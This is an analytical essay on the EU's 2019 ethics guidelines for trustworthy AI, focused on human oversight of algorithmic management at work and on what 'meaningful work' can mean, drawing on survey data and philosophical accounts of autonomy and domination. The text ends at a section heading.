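# Human oversight of AI at work and the aim of meaningful work

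## Background: AI at work and the EU ethics guidelines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) at work means the arrangements by which people can monitor, question, override or stop an AI system that an employer uses. In April 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), wrote that respect for human autonomy requires such oversight over work processes, and that AI should aim to create meaningful work. The effect of these two demands on a particular warehouse or office depends first on how the people there come into contact with AI.

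### Software that manages and software that helps

In algorithmic management, software assigns, monitors, evaluates or sanctions work in place of a manager. In a warehouse, for example, a program works out the quickest route through the shelves, a voice in a headset tells the worker which item to pick next, and a handheld device records the worker's speed as a "pick rate", which the employer can rank against other workers' rates. The European Training Foundation's *The impact of AI on labour markets* (2026), a research review by an EU agency, identifies logistics and warehousing as the traditional sectors that rely most on such systems. Assistive AI, by contrast, is AI that a worker instructs and uses to do a task. For example, a clerk asks a chatbot for a draft reply to a customer, rewrites the second paragraph and sends it.

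This affects who could oversee the system. The clerk oversees the chatbot, at least if there is time to read the draft before it goes out. The warehouse worker has no such power over the route or the ranking, so someone with authority over the system has to step in, or the employer has to give the worker a way to object.

The European Training Foundation follows the researcher Laura Nurski in separating a firm's production from its governance, which covers the planning, staffing and monitoring around production. AI in production mostly changes which tasks people do and how many people the firm needs. AI in governance has more effect on the quality of the work. When it helps to hire, promote or dismiss people, it also affects who gets the work. Some products do both. Call-centre software, for example, may suggest an answer to the agent while scoring the agent's tone of voice.

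Algorithmic management does not need AI, and its roots are much older. The European Training Foundation traces it to bureaucracy and to scientific management, the early twentieth-century practice of timing and standardising each step of a job. Digital platforms such as Uber were the first to give software nearly all of a manager's role, and ordinary employers have since adopted parts of this approach. Under a broad definition, shift-planning software that follows a few fixed rules counts as algorithmic management. The *Algorithmic management policy orientation note* (2023) from BusinessEurope, a European employers' federation, uses a narrower definition that covers only AI that automates managerial tasks. Estimates of how common algorithmic management is depend heavily on the definition used.

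### How common algorithmic management is

The highest figures come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, which questioned over 6,000 mid-level managers in the United States, Japan and four European countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain). The polling company Ipsos did the fieldwork between June and August 2024, and the managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists the 15 possible uses of software that the survey covered: four for instructing workers, seven for monitoring them and four for evaluating them. A firm counted as an adopter if it had software for just one of these uses, even if the software contained no AI and only collected data on workers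 without processing it.

| Share of firms using software for this purpose, 2024 (%) | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 15 uses | 90 | 79 | 40 |
| Instructing workers | 90 | 69 | 25 |
| Monitoring workers | 90 | 67 | 32 |
| Evaluating workers | 90 | 35 | 11 |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55 | 6 | 8 |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67 | 4 | 1 |

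In the top row, Europe looks fairly close to the United States, but in the bottom row American firms are about 17 times as likely as European ones to use the software. The gap is smaller for software that rewards good performance, which 83 per cent of American firms use, against 13 per cent in Europe. More than three-quarters of American firms use at least ten of the 15 tools, while European firms typically use three to five. Stan points out that a French firm with one rota tool and an American firm that times its staff, analyses their conversations and automates sanctions both count as adopters in the headline figure.

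Stan attributes the wide sanction gap to the law and reports that the OECD does the same. But in its own brief, the OECD lists regulation as only one of several possible reasons why firms avoid the more consequential tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and the strength of social dialogue (talks between employers and employees' representatives). A survey taken at one moment in six countries cannot separate these. The category is also loose, since the OECD's definition covers partial as well as full automation. It includes a program that sends out warnings by itself and, presumably, one that prepares a case for a manager to decide.

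These percentages count firms, and a firm counts as an adopter if it uses even one tool, however few of its staff deal with it. Surveys of workers give much lower numbers. In the European Working Conditions Survey of 2024, cited by the European Training Foundation, 17 per cent of EU workers said that a computer program monitors their performance to a large or some extent, and 16 per cent said that one allocates their tasks. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) summarises a separate survey of more than 70,000 workers, in which 24 per cent said that their schedules were set automatically and 37 per cent said that AI or other tools monitored their working hours. Thirty per cent used AI tools themselves, mostly for writing and translation. Workers may undercount, because a manager who follows a program's recommendation need not mention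 the program. Still, roughly one in six to one in four seems a better estimate of the share of EU workers under algorithmic management than the 79 per cent figure for firms.

The newest figures are from a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll for the EU institutions, which the Commission published on 14 October 2026. It covered small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" companies (those somewhat too large to count as medium-sized). According to EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026), 42 per cent use AI or algorithmic management, and another 21 per cent plan to. The poll defined algorithmic management as digital systems, with or without AI, that help managers organise the workforce or make decisions about tasks, schedules, performance or staffing.

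Because of the "or" in that result, the 42 per cent includes firms whose only AI is a customer chatbot, even though the chatbot does not manage anyone. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that, among firms that already have such tools, customer service is the most common use, at 47 per cent, while 36 per cent use them to monitor performance and productivity and 30 per cent for logistics, planning and staff scheduling. About 15 per cent of all the companies polled (36 per cent of the 42 per cent) therefore use the tools to monitor performance and productivity.

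Counts of AI alone are lower still. Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 per cent a year earlier. Another year of growth probably explains part of the gap between this figure and 42 per cent, and the wider definition explains another part.

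In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of the companies also said that people take the decisions, and only 2 per cent of decisions were fully automated, EUbusiness reports. Forty-nine per cent do not trust AI or automated systems with decisions about staff. Employers reported these figures about their own practice, and a manager who accepts every recommendation without reading it would still count as a person taking the decision.

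### What employers hope for, and what employees may gain or lose

Employers hope that AI will increase output and make supervision cheaper. A program can monitor many workers at any hour and in any place, which would otherwise take many supervisors. According to a study cited by the European Training Foundation, 28 per cent of US employers were already using data tools in 2020 to take over line managers' duties in assigning tasks and managing performance. Employers are also attracted by the consistency of a program, which applies the same rule to everybody, whereas a supervisor might give friends the good shifts.

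The managers in the OECD survey saw some of this happen. Sixty per cent said the tools had improved the quality of their decisions, mainly through more information and more speed, though the survey did not test this perception against results. The managers disagreed about favouritism. Those in the United States commonly thought the software reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. Nearly two-thirds of the users had at least one worry. Twenty-eight per cent found it unclear who answers for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations. Not being able to follow the logic makes it harder for managers to oversee the software, because it is hard to correct a recommendation without knowing where it came from.

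The fullest survey evidence from employees is now rather old. In early 2022, before chatbots such as ChatGPT were in general use, the OECD surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, and interviewed people at 90 firms. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence, job quality and inclusiveness* reports that about four in five of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and 63 per cent said they enjoyed their jobs more. AI also made some work physically safer. At an Austrian manufacturer, workers used to risk accidents when operating a machine that straightens steel rods, but AI now controls the machine while they watch from behind a barrier. In 84 per cent of the case studies, the wages of the workers most affected stayed the same, and in 15 per cent they rose. However, more than 40 per cent of workers in both sectors expected AI to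 push wages down over the next ten years.

Respondents gave mixed answers about discretion, meaning a worker's room to decide how to do the job. Nearly 60 per cent said AI gave them more control over the order of their tasks, while about 20 per cent said it gave them less. Three-quarters said AI had made them work faster. Where the employer's AI collected data on workers, more than half worried about their privacy. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that 62 per cent of these workers in finance and 56 per cent in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of the data collection.

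Only 6 to 7 per cent of these workers said that AI managed them, and as a group they were less positive than workers who dealt with AI in other ways. The survey also left out anyone who had lost a job when their employer introduced AI. Its positive averages therefore mostly reflect experiences of assistive AI among people who kept their jobs.

Later studies of algorithmic management are more negative. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite research by Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, which links algorithmic performance monitoring to job strain, exhaustion and conflict between work and family. A large survey of Swedish warehouse workers, published by the think tank FEPS, found that workers under more algorithmic control reported less autonomy and trust and heavier workloads. These findings are correlations, and employers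 may install monitoring where the work was already hard and closely supervised, in which case the job itself would explain some of the harm. But the findings are consistent with the European Training Foundation's conclusion from the wider literature that workers tend to benefit most when AI supports them, and less when it controls and monitors their work.

Job security is the loss people voice the most fear about, but so far it is the least visible in aggregate figures. The European Training Foundation estimates that AI's effect on total employment is close to zero, with slower growth in the occupations that are easiest to automate and a possible squeeze on entry-level jobs. The headline of the Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026) indicates that economists at the European Central Bank reached a similar view of European companies. This may change, since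 AI tools have improved considerably since the period such studies cover.

### The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI

The guidelines that link oversight at work to autonomy are older than nearly all of this evidence. In June 2018 the European Commission created a High-Level Expert Group on AI to draft ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, according to the group's coordinator (Smuha, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group had 52 members from academia, industry and civil society (*Towards a responsible innovation*). It was independent, so the guidelines do not state the Commission's official position. A first draft in December 2018 drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019).

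The guidelines are voluntary and are meant for people who build and use AI. An employer does not break the law by ignoring them. EU law binds employers through other texts, such as the data protection rules and the later AI Act.

Trustworthy AI, in the group's sense, is lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines spell this out in three layers, from the general to the practical. At the top stand four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which asks that people be able to understand what a system does and why. Below them come seven requirements for AI systems:

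- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The bottom layer is an assessment list, a set of questions an organisation can use to check its own system against each requirement. Companies and other organisations tried out the list from June to December 2019, and in July 2020 the group presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. It is meant for developers and for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. At work, the deployer is usually the employer. The organisation answers the questions itself, and the guidelines do not provide for an outside body to check the answers.

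An employer who starts from the principle of autonomy is therefore led to the requirement of human agency and oversight, and then to questions about the particular system. The passage on work is in the top layer, under respect for human autonomy.

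## The EU guidelines: why respect for autonomy calls for oversight at work

The expert group derived the need for oversight at work from autonomy in one short paragraph on page 12 of the final guidelines. Most of the argument is coherent, but the group gave no reason for the step that leads to oversight, and most of the objections start there.

### The paragraph, sentence by sentence

The group sees the EU's fundamental rights as a way to secure people's freedom and autonomy. It says that people who deal with AI must be able to keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves" and take part in the democratic process. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the group counts everyone who engages with a system, directly or indirectly, as an end-user. The requirement therefore seems to cover a shop assistant who never opens the scheduling software and only receives a rota from it.

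The guidelines then say that AI systems should not "unjustifiably" subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd people. A scheduling app, for example, would condition shop assistants if it gave them points for accepting late shifts until accepting became a habit. It would herd them if it showed everyone only the shifts that management wanted to fill. Because "unjustifiably" applies to all six verbs, the guidelines allow subordination that is justified. They do not explain what would justify it, which matters a great deal in a workplace, where some people give orders to others all day.

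The EU guidelines say that AI should strengthen people's cognitive, social and cultural skills. The division of functions between people and AI should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice", which means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems. The guidelines also express the hope that AI will support people at work and help to create meaningful work.

As an argument, it runs roughly like this:

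1. People who deal with AI must be able to keep their self-determination.
2. They lose it if AI subordinates, coerces, deceives, manipulates, conditions or herds them without justification.
3. Whether that happens depends on how an organisation divides functions between people and the system.
4. The division must therefore leave people a meaningful opportunity to choose.
5. People have this opportunity only if a human oversees the work processes.
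6. Organisations must therefore secure human oversight over work processes.

The third step is only implicit in the text, but it is hard to dispute. The fifth is the weak one, because the group joined choice to oversight with the words "This means", as if the two were the same thing, when either can exist without the other. A supervisor may watch the scheduling software closely and correct its mistakes while the assistants still have to work the shifts it assigns. And a simple program that lets assistants pick their own shifts from a list gives them a choice even if no supervisor ever looks at it.

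The phrase "work processes in AI systems" is also ambiguous. It can mean the system's own operations, such as the calculation that turns a sales forecast into a rota. Two early readers took it more or less that way. *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, from the German think tank cep, paraphrases the principle as people keeping "oversight over AI", and the law firm Pinsent Masons writes of controls over "AI systems and processes". But the phrase can also mean the human work that an employer organises around the system, such as who works when, at what pace, and with what room to object. Someone overseeing that work would check whether the rota leaves people enough sleep as well as whether the forecast is sound.

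The wording "in AI systems" suggests the system's own operations, but the context suggests human work, since the next sentence is about the "work sphere". The guidelines' assessment list also includes questions about whether an organisation uses the system in a "work and labour process" and whether it guards against overreliance on the system "for work processes", which can hardly mean the system's internal operations. A passage that Smuha quotes from the guidelines brings the two meanings closer. It extends trustworthiness to all the people and processes in a system's "socio-technical context", meaning the technology together with the people and organisations around it. On that view, someone has to oversee the rota, the manager who publishes it and the assistant who works it.

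### Three forms of oversight and one rota

The guidelines name three ways to organise oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. An example shows how they differ. Every Thursday, a program at a supermarket with 60 employees drafts the rota for the week after next, using sales forecasts, contracts and the hours people have said they can work. This week it has given three late shifts to Ana, who looks after her father in the evenings.

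A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which here means every weekly run. The store manager goes through the draft before the staff see it, notices Ana's late shifts and swaps two of them. The group wrote that such intervention is in many cases neither possible nor desirable. It is feasible for a weekly rota, but not for software that hands out a new task every few seconds.

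A human on the loop can intervene while the system is being designed and then monitors how it runs. The supermarket chain's planning department might set a limit of two late shifts a week for anyone with caring duties, and check every month whether the late shifts keep falling on the same people. No one approves the rota itself before it goes out. Ana is protected if the department thought of carers when it wrote the rules, but otherwise she has to wait until her case shows up in the monthly figures.

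A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides whether, when and how to use it. The chain's directors might let the program forecast how many people each store needs but leave the teams to fill the shifts themselves. They might also switch it off over Christmas, or let store managers override any shift. An employer can combine the three forms of oversight, and a sensible employer probably would.

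All three definitions describe a capability, which a person can have without using it. A store manager who could change any shift but rubber-stamps every rota unread still counts as a human in the loop. The definitions also don't require the human to be the person whose work the system organises. The store manager, the planning department and the directors all qualify, and Ana may have no part in the oversight.

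The group added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. For instance, a chain that publishes rotas for 400 stores without approval should first run the program on last year's data to check for illegally short rest periods and see whether part-timers get the worst hours. It should also give a named person the authority to withdraw the program. Replacing oversight with testing and governance makes good sense if the purpose of oversight is to prevent mistakes, but less if the purpose is self-determination, because even a thousand successful tests give Ana no more say over her evenings.

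### What changed between the draft and the final text

On work, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) differed a good deal from the final text.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Subordination | Autonomy means freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems | AI systems should not "unjustifiably" subordinate or coerce people |
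| Refusing AI | Consumers and users have a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decisions, to opt out and to withdraw | No general right to opt out; a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Workers' say | A right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI operates at work | Informing, consulting and involving workers, as an example of stakeholder participation |
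| Departing from a recommendation | Users, particularly at work, may deviate from what the system recommends | Human-in-command can include setting levels of discretion or securing the ability to override |
| Forms of oversight | "Different levels or instances", without names | Human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command |
| When to test more | The more autonomy the system has | The less oversight a human can exercise |
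| Meaningful work | No mention | An aim of AI at work |

The right to decide how AI operates at work appeared in footnote 13, attached to a sentence about the rights of consumers and users. It went further than a right to be consulted, because it would let staff stop a plan that an employer could otherwise carry out over their objections. It was also hard to apply, since 60 shop assistants cannot each decide how one scheduling program works, and the footnote gave no rule for settling a disagreement between one assistant and the rest. A second sentence suggested protecting the decision-making capabilities of anyone who uses AI in a job, so that the person "is not constrained by the use of an AI system". Taken literally, this would have ruled out much ordinary warehouse software, whose purpose is to tell people where to go next.

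The draft's requirement on human oversight gave the "user" of the system the right to deviate. A clerk with a chatbot is clearly its user, but the user of the supermarket's scheduler may well be the store manager, in which case Ana had no such right under the draft either. The final text moved the idea to the description of human-in-command, which "can include" the power to override a decision, among other powers. Whoever governs the system may therefore grant or withhold that power.

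The final text keeps the draft's phrase about full and effective self-determination and its call for special attention where power is unequal, as between employers and their staff. It also adds things that help workers, including the assessment questions about labour processes, the line on consulting workers, and a footnote to the principle of fairness that mentions the right to join a trade union as a way of contesting decisions. On balance, though, the final version offers workers less power to decide for themselves and employers more guidance on organising supervision.

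The group adopted the final text by consensus. Smuha reports that all the members signed it and none used the right to attach a dissenting opinion, although according to the text's first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. The wording therefore shows what such a mixed group could jointly accept, but is poor evidence of what any one member thought about workers' rights.

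### Whose autonomy an override protects

Suppose Ana asks the store manager to take her off a late shift, and he overrides the software to do it. The override gives her back some control over her life. Now suppose the software had given her the early shifts she asked for, and the manager uses the same power to move her to late ones because he wants a friend to have the mornings. In both cases a human made a meaningful choice, but the principle began with people's self-determination over *themselves*, and the manager was deciding about somebody else.

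One reply is that managers also have autonomy to protect. A store manager is usually an employee, and one who can only pass on a program's orders has lost much of the job. In its *AI ethics guidelines* (2019), a response to the draft, the European managers' association CEC asked for a human evaluator and decision maker "at all critical moments at least", ideally one with ethical knowledge and relevant skills. This is a fair concern about managers' work, but it does not show that the people under them keep any self-determination.

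A better reply treats the override as an indirect protection for the worker. Ana cannot argue with the scheduler about her father, but a manager who can override it can listen to her and act on what she says. This protection depends on whether she can reach the manager, whether he has the time and some reason to listen, and whether she has somewhere else to go if he refuses. The oversight paragraph leaves out these conditions. The part of the guidelines on human agency comes closer to this kind of protection. Under it, users should be able to understand a system well enough to make informed decisions and, where possible, to challenge it. Again, much depends on whether "user" includes the person on the rota.

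Part of the confusion comes from wording that presents AI systems as subordinating people. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, conclude that an AI system cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone, since it is not a moral agent and has no duties. There are standards for how a system ought to be, but designers, employers and other people have the duty to meet them. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, similarly argue that certain algorithms in ride-hailing and food delivery sustain a system in which a company's owners and managers dominate its workers.

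This is a serious problem for the derivation. If Ana's employer is using the scheduler to subordinate her, a supervisor whom the employer appoints, instructs and can dismiss is a rather odd remedy, at least without further safeguards. A human supervisor would be the natural remedy if the scheduler itself were subordinating her.

### Employment already involves subordination

Employees followed orders for much of the day long before computers scheduled their shifts. Since 1986, the EU's Court of Justice has defined a worker as someone who performs services for and under the direction of another person in return for pay. If direction by someone else is part of employment, nobody keeps full self-determination at work, and it seems unfair to require software to provide it when no foreman ever did.

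The word "unjustifiably" can resolve this problem, because it leaves room for subordination that is justified. Ana agreed to work under direction when she took the job, so her consent justifies some subordination. But her contract leaves most of the details open, and she agreed to it with a certain kind of direction in mind. A human supervisor of 60 people cannot plan every minute of everyone's day, but software can, so an employer can use far more of the authority the contract formally gives than was practical before. On this reading, the extra subordination that AI makes possible violates the principle unless there is a good reason for it.

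The guidelines do not specify whether an employer should compare the software with the previous boss, an average boss or a good one. This is a problem because some supervisors were domineering, and a program that replaces one of them may leave people freer than before.

A different understanding of freedom avoids some of this difficulty. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit revived an ancient Roman idea that a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over them, meaning power they have no way to check. Pettit calls this domination. The standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is unfree because the master could interfere at any time and the slave has to keep him pleased. Interference need not dominate people if they control it, as citizens control tax law in a working democracy. Hamilton (2025) applies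 the idea to advertising and social media algorithms in *Digital Domination* and describes freedom as the absence of unaccountable power.

Employment can pass this test even though it involves orders, provided the employer has to answer for them. The group left the meaning of "unjustifiably" open, but on this test subordination is unjustified when the people subject to it have no effective way to contest it. The test also changes the verdict on the manager's override. A store manager who may alter any shift for any reason holds the kind of power that Pettit objects to, even if he uses it kindly. Ana might be less at his mercy if a program assigned the shifts by fixed, published rules. An override protects her only if it comes with checks, such as a duty to give reasons, an appeal to someone else, or a say for the staff through a union or an elected works council.

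In *Private Government* (2017), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that a firm is therefore a government. It is a private one if the people under it have no standing to ask what it is doing or why. Anderson accepts that firms need managers and hierarchy, but objects that managers do not answer to the workers they manage. She rejects the usual reply that workers can always quit, pointing out that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

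In a response printed in the same book, the economist Tyler Cowen argues that competition for staff restrains firms more than Anderson allows. Pettit himself has argued that nobody is at the mercy of a particular employer in a labour market where another job is easy to find. How far that helps depends on the market and on what other employers do. Ana gains little by leaving if every supermarket in town uses the same scheduler. Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, finds a similar weakness in the common defence of gig work as a free choice of when, where and how to work. In his view, this defence hides serious threats to gig workers' liberty. Anderson also wrote mainly about the United States, where most employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. European employers face more legal checks, so her argument applies less well to them.

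The republican view preserves the link between autonomy and oversight, but it leaves out part of what people mean by autonomy. Warehouse staff would not be under arbitrary power if their elected representatives had negotiated the picking software, could see its rules and could get them changed. But a picker might still spend eight hours following a voice in a headset, with no decisions to make. There is little wrong with this by Pettit's test, but anyone who takes "full and effective self-determination" literally would object strongly. People use autonomy at work to mean both protection from arbitrary bosses and room to use one's own judgement, and oversight is much better suited to providing the protection.

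### Handing decisions to AI by choice

Many people are glad to hand over some decisions. A delivery driver who hates reading maps lets the navigation system choose the road, and it would be strange to tell her that she has lost her autonomy. The draft guidelines took their principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that allowed for such choices. The review *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* quotes Floridi and colleagues as saying that in adopting AI "we willingly cede some of our decision-making power to machines". Their condition is that people keep the power to decide *which* decisions to take themselves and can take back a decision they have handed over.

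On this account, the driver needs to be able to switch off the navigation and drive her own way, but she doesn't need anyone to check every turn. Her ability to switch it off is a small version of human-in-command, with the worker in command. She also needs to remember how to read a map, because if deskilling has gone far enough, she can take the decision back only in theory.

Employees are often less free than they seem to choose whether to delegate decisions to machines. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence observed in the draft that people are increasingly "willing and expected" to do so, and for an employee the expectation can matter more than the willingness. If the employer sets the number of deliveries on the assumption that everyone follows the navigation system, a driver who prefers her own route is formally free to take it, but she will miss the target if she does.

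It also matters whose decision somebody is delegating. The driver hands over a decision about her own route, but the store manager who leaves the rota to the scheduler hands over decisions about 60 other people's evenings, and his willingness isn't evidence of theirs. Judith Simon, a member of the Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, makes the general point in its *Mensch und Maschine* that delegating human activities to machines can affect different groups in very different ways. The council holds that delegation should in principle extend people's capacity to act. The scheduler probably extends the manager's capacity, but it may reduce Ana's.

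Sometimes a worker should not be free to delegate even their own task. A recruiter who would happily let software reject applicants still owes those applicants some attention. In such cases, a duty to oversee AI *restricts* the overseer's autonomy. An employee who must read and sign off 300 recommendations a day may reasonably feel like an assistant to the software.

### Accuracy, responsibility and dignity as other grounds

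Because the argument from autonomy to oversight is so indirect, one of the other reasons for oversight may justify it better. The guidelines allow for this, since they state that oversight helps to prevent "other adverse effects" as well as the loss of autonomy.

The most obvious reason for oversight is accuracy, since software makes mistakes and a person may catch them. But this reason holds only as long as people do catch them, which has to be tested by experiment, and it weakens as the software improves. If reviewers made a scheduling program's rotas worse, accuracy would be a reason to keep them away from it. Accuracy also does not justify oversight of a rota that is accurate but unwelcome. Ana's objection would apply even if the program were right that the shop needs three more people on Thursday evenings.

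Responsibility is a stronger reason for human oversight, because it does not require the human to be better than the machine. Someone has to answer for a decision, and software cannot. CEC based its call for a human decision maker on this, placing responsibility and liability for errors or biases in a system's design with those in charge of it. The Deutscher Ethikrat likewise warns against letting responsibility become diffuse or letting people evade it. Some managers in the OECD's survey had the same worry. But a director who answers to the shareholders for the rota meets the requirement that someone be responsible, even if no employee has any say. And if the employer names a supervisor as responsible without giving that person the time or authority to change anything, the employer has mainly decided in advance whom to blame.

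Dignity is closest to what the group had in mind. The draft started from dignity, reasoning that people have value simply because they are human and should therefore be free to make choices about their own lives. The final text describes dignity as respect for people as moral subjects, rather than "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated", and three of those verbs appear again in the paragraph on autonomy. Dignity, unlike accuracy, can explain why an employer should hear a person out before dismissing them even if the software has the facts right and the hearing will probably change nothing. But it gives little reason to oversee minor decisions, since few people would feel degraded because no human had reviewed the order in which they fetched boxes from a shelf. A hearing also does little for anybody's dignity if a tired supervisor just reads out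 the program's verdict.

These grounds also call for different overseers. Accuracy requires someone who understands the data, who could be an outside auditor who never meets the staff. Responsibility requires a named person with real authority, and dignity requires someone who will listen to the employee concerned. Of the four, only autonomy is a reason to give workers themselves some of the control. Footnote 13 of the draft called for this, but an employer can set up any of the three forms of oversight in the final guidelines without giving workers any control.

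## The EU guidelines: what meaningful work can mean

The guidelines give "the creation of meaningful work" as an aim for AI but do not define it. Including this aim was unusual. *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work* (Bankins and Formosa, 2023) reports that a 2019 meta-analysis of AI ethics guidelines identified 11 principles, none of which mentions meaningful work directly. Employers who pursue the aim therefore have no standard definition to use, and the expert group's own checklist is the best place to start looking for one.

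### What the assessment list asks about work

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (ALTAI), the revised checklist of July 2020, repeats the aim almost word for word in a subsection called "Impact on Work and Skills". The subsection then lists five questions, three of which have a follow-up. None of them uses the word "meaningful", and the glossary has no entry for meaningful work, so readers have to infer what the group meant from the topics the questions cover.

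Jonas is an invented employee who handles household claims at an insurer. He reads the file, phones the customer, sometimes sends an assessor to look at a wet ceiling, and decides what the insurer will pay. The insurer now plans to buy AI that reads each claim and drafts the decision.

The first question on the list is whether the system affects human work and work arrangements. It plainly does for Jonas. But the question has no follow-up and does not separate good effects from bad ones, so the insurer can answer "yes" without committing to anything.

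The next question is whether the organisation informed and consulted the affected workers and their representatives, such as trade unions or works councils, before introducing the system. This implies that people should have some say in how their work changes. The timing matters because once the insurer has signed the contract, Jonas and his colleagues can influence only the details. But managers could truthfully answer "yes" after a meeting where they listened to every objection and changed nothing. The group also suggests who might fill in the list, including data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. Jonas could be on that team, but the group's examples do not include works council members.

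The next question on the list is whether the organisation has made sure that the effects on work are well understood, and whether workers know how the system operates and what it can and cannot do. This matters for oversight at least as much as for meaningful work. If the AI reads the claim form but ignores the photographs, Jonas needs to know, or he will spend his time checking the wrong drafts.

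The question closest to the content of the job is whether the system could deskill the workforce and what the organisation has done about it. This implies that losing a skill is bad even if the AI's decisions are good. However, workers can keep a skill without using it in their daily work. The insurer could send Jonas on a refresher course every spring and have him approve drafts for the rest of the year. It could also protect the skills of "the workforce" by keeping four specialists in practice while forty other handlers forget how to assess a claim.

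The list's final questions are whether the system promotes or requires new digital skills and whether the organisation offers training. In *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI*, Willems, Hotan and colleagues (2025) object to treating training as the only remedy, though not to training itself. In their view, this presents technology as a force that nobody controls and leaves workers with nothing to do but adapt. They also argue that the tasks in a job depend on each other, so an employer cannot remove one and expect the rest to stay the same. For example, when the Dutch police used a crime-prediction system, somebody had to interpret its predictions for managers. The people who took on this new role gained power over what officers did in the field, a change that training the officers would not have addressed.

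Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, cite a study of customer service in which automation took over the simple requests. The staff found more meaning in the emotional support that remained, but they missed the easy tasks that had given them a break. Something similar could happen to Jonas if the AI settled all the broken-window claims and left him the disputed fire claims.

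### Purpose, recognition and pay

Judging by these questions, meaningful work is work in which people have a say, understand their tools and keep learning. The group addresses discretion elsewhere in the list, under human agency, where it asks whether a system might make users rely on it too much or might interfere with their decisions. The questions about work do not cover whether the job serves a purpose, whether anyone appreciates the person who does it, or what it pays.

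Leaving out pay can reasonably be defended, because many researchers separate meaningful work from decent work, the minimum that every job should offer. Ghosh and colleagues count working hours, security, pay and working conditions as part of decency, and purpose, accomplishment, good relationships and pride as part of meaning. In early 2024 they interviewed 24 people, a third each from IT, healthcare and services such as restaurants, and asked them to imagine working with an AI of their choice. The IT and healthcare workers expected better hours but a poorer social image, since others might assume that the AI did most of the job. The service workers expected higher standing but no better hours. The group was small and many of them had hardly used AI, but their expectations show why one question about "impact on work" is too coarse, because the same system could make a job more decent and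 less meaningful.

This defence does not cover purpose and recognition, which almost any account of meaningful work would include. The group invites organisations to add their own questions, so the insurer could add some about both, but it would need a view of what makes work meaningful.

### Work that leaves room for one's own plans

One tradition in philosophy ties meaning to autonomy. In *Meaningful Work* (1982), the American philosopher Adina Schwartz discusses Adam Smith's pin factory, where each worker repeats one small operation all day. She starts from the claim that a just society respects all its members as autonomous people. For her, being autonomous means making plans, pursuing them and adjusting them in the light of experience over a whole life, so choosing between one routine job and another is not enough. People in routine jobs spend most of their working hours carrying out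 other people's plans. Schwartz adds that such work makes them less able, and less inclined, to plan the rest of their lives. She concludes that society should reorganise work so that nobody's job consists mainly of carrying out other people's decisions.

There is some empirical support for her claim about the rest of life. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed several hundred American men in 1964 and again in 1974. They found that complex work made the men more flexible thinkers over the decade, although flexible thinkers also moved into more complex work. These findings don't show that dull jobs leave people unable to run their own lives.

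Beate Roessler defends a similar position in *Meaningful Work: Arguments from Autonomy* (2012). She stresses that most people have to work and that work shapes the person who does it, so society cannot treat the quality of work as a matter of taste, like the choice of a hobby.

On this account, whether Jonas's work is meaningful depends on what the insurer leaves for him to decide. If he approves drafts at a pace the software sets, his work has lost its meaning, even if many customers are grateful to him. More varied tasks would not help much, because someone else would still do the planning.

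The weakness is that a job can leave plenty of room for planning and still be worthless. For example, a team that runs a telephone fraud may set its own targets, divide the calls as it likes and revise its own script.

### Work that people value and that has value

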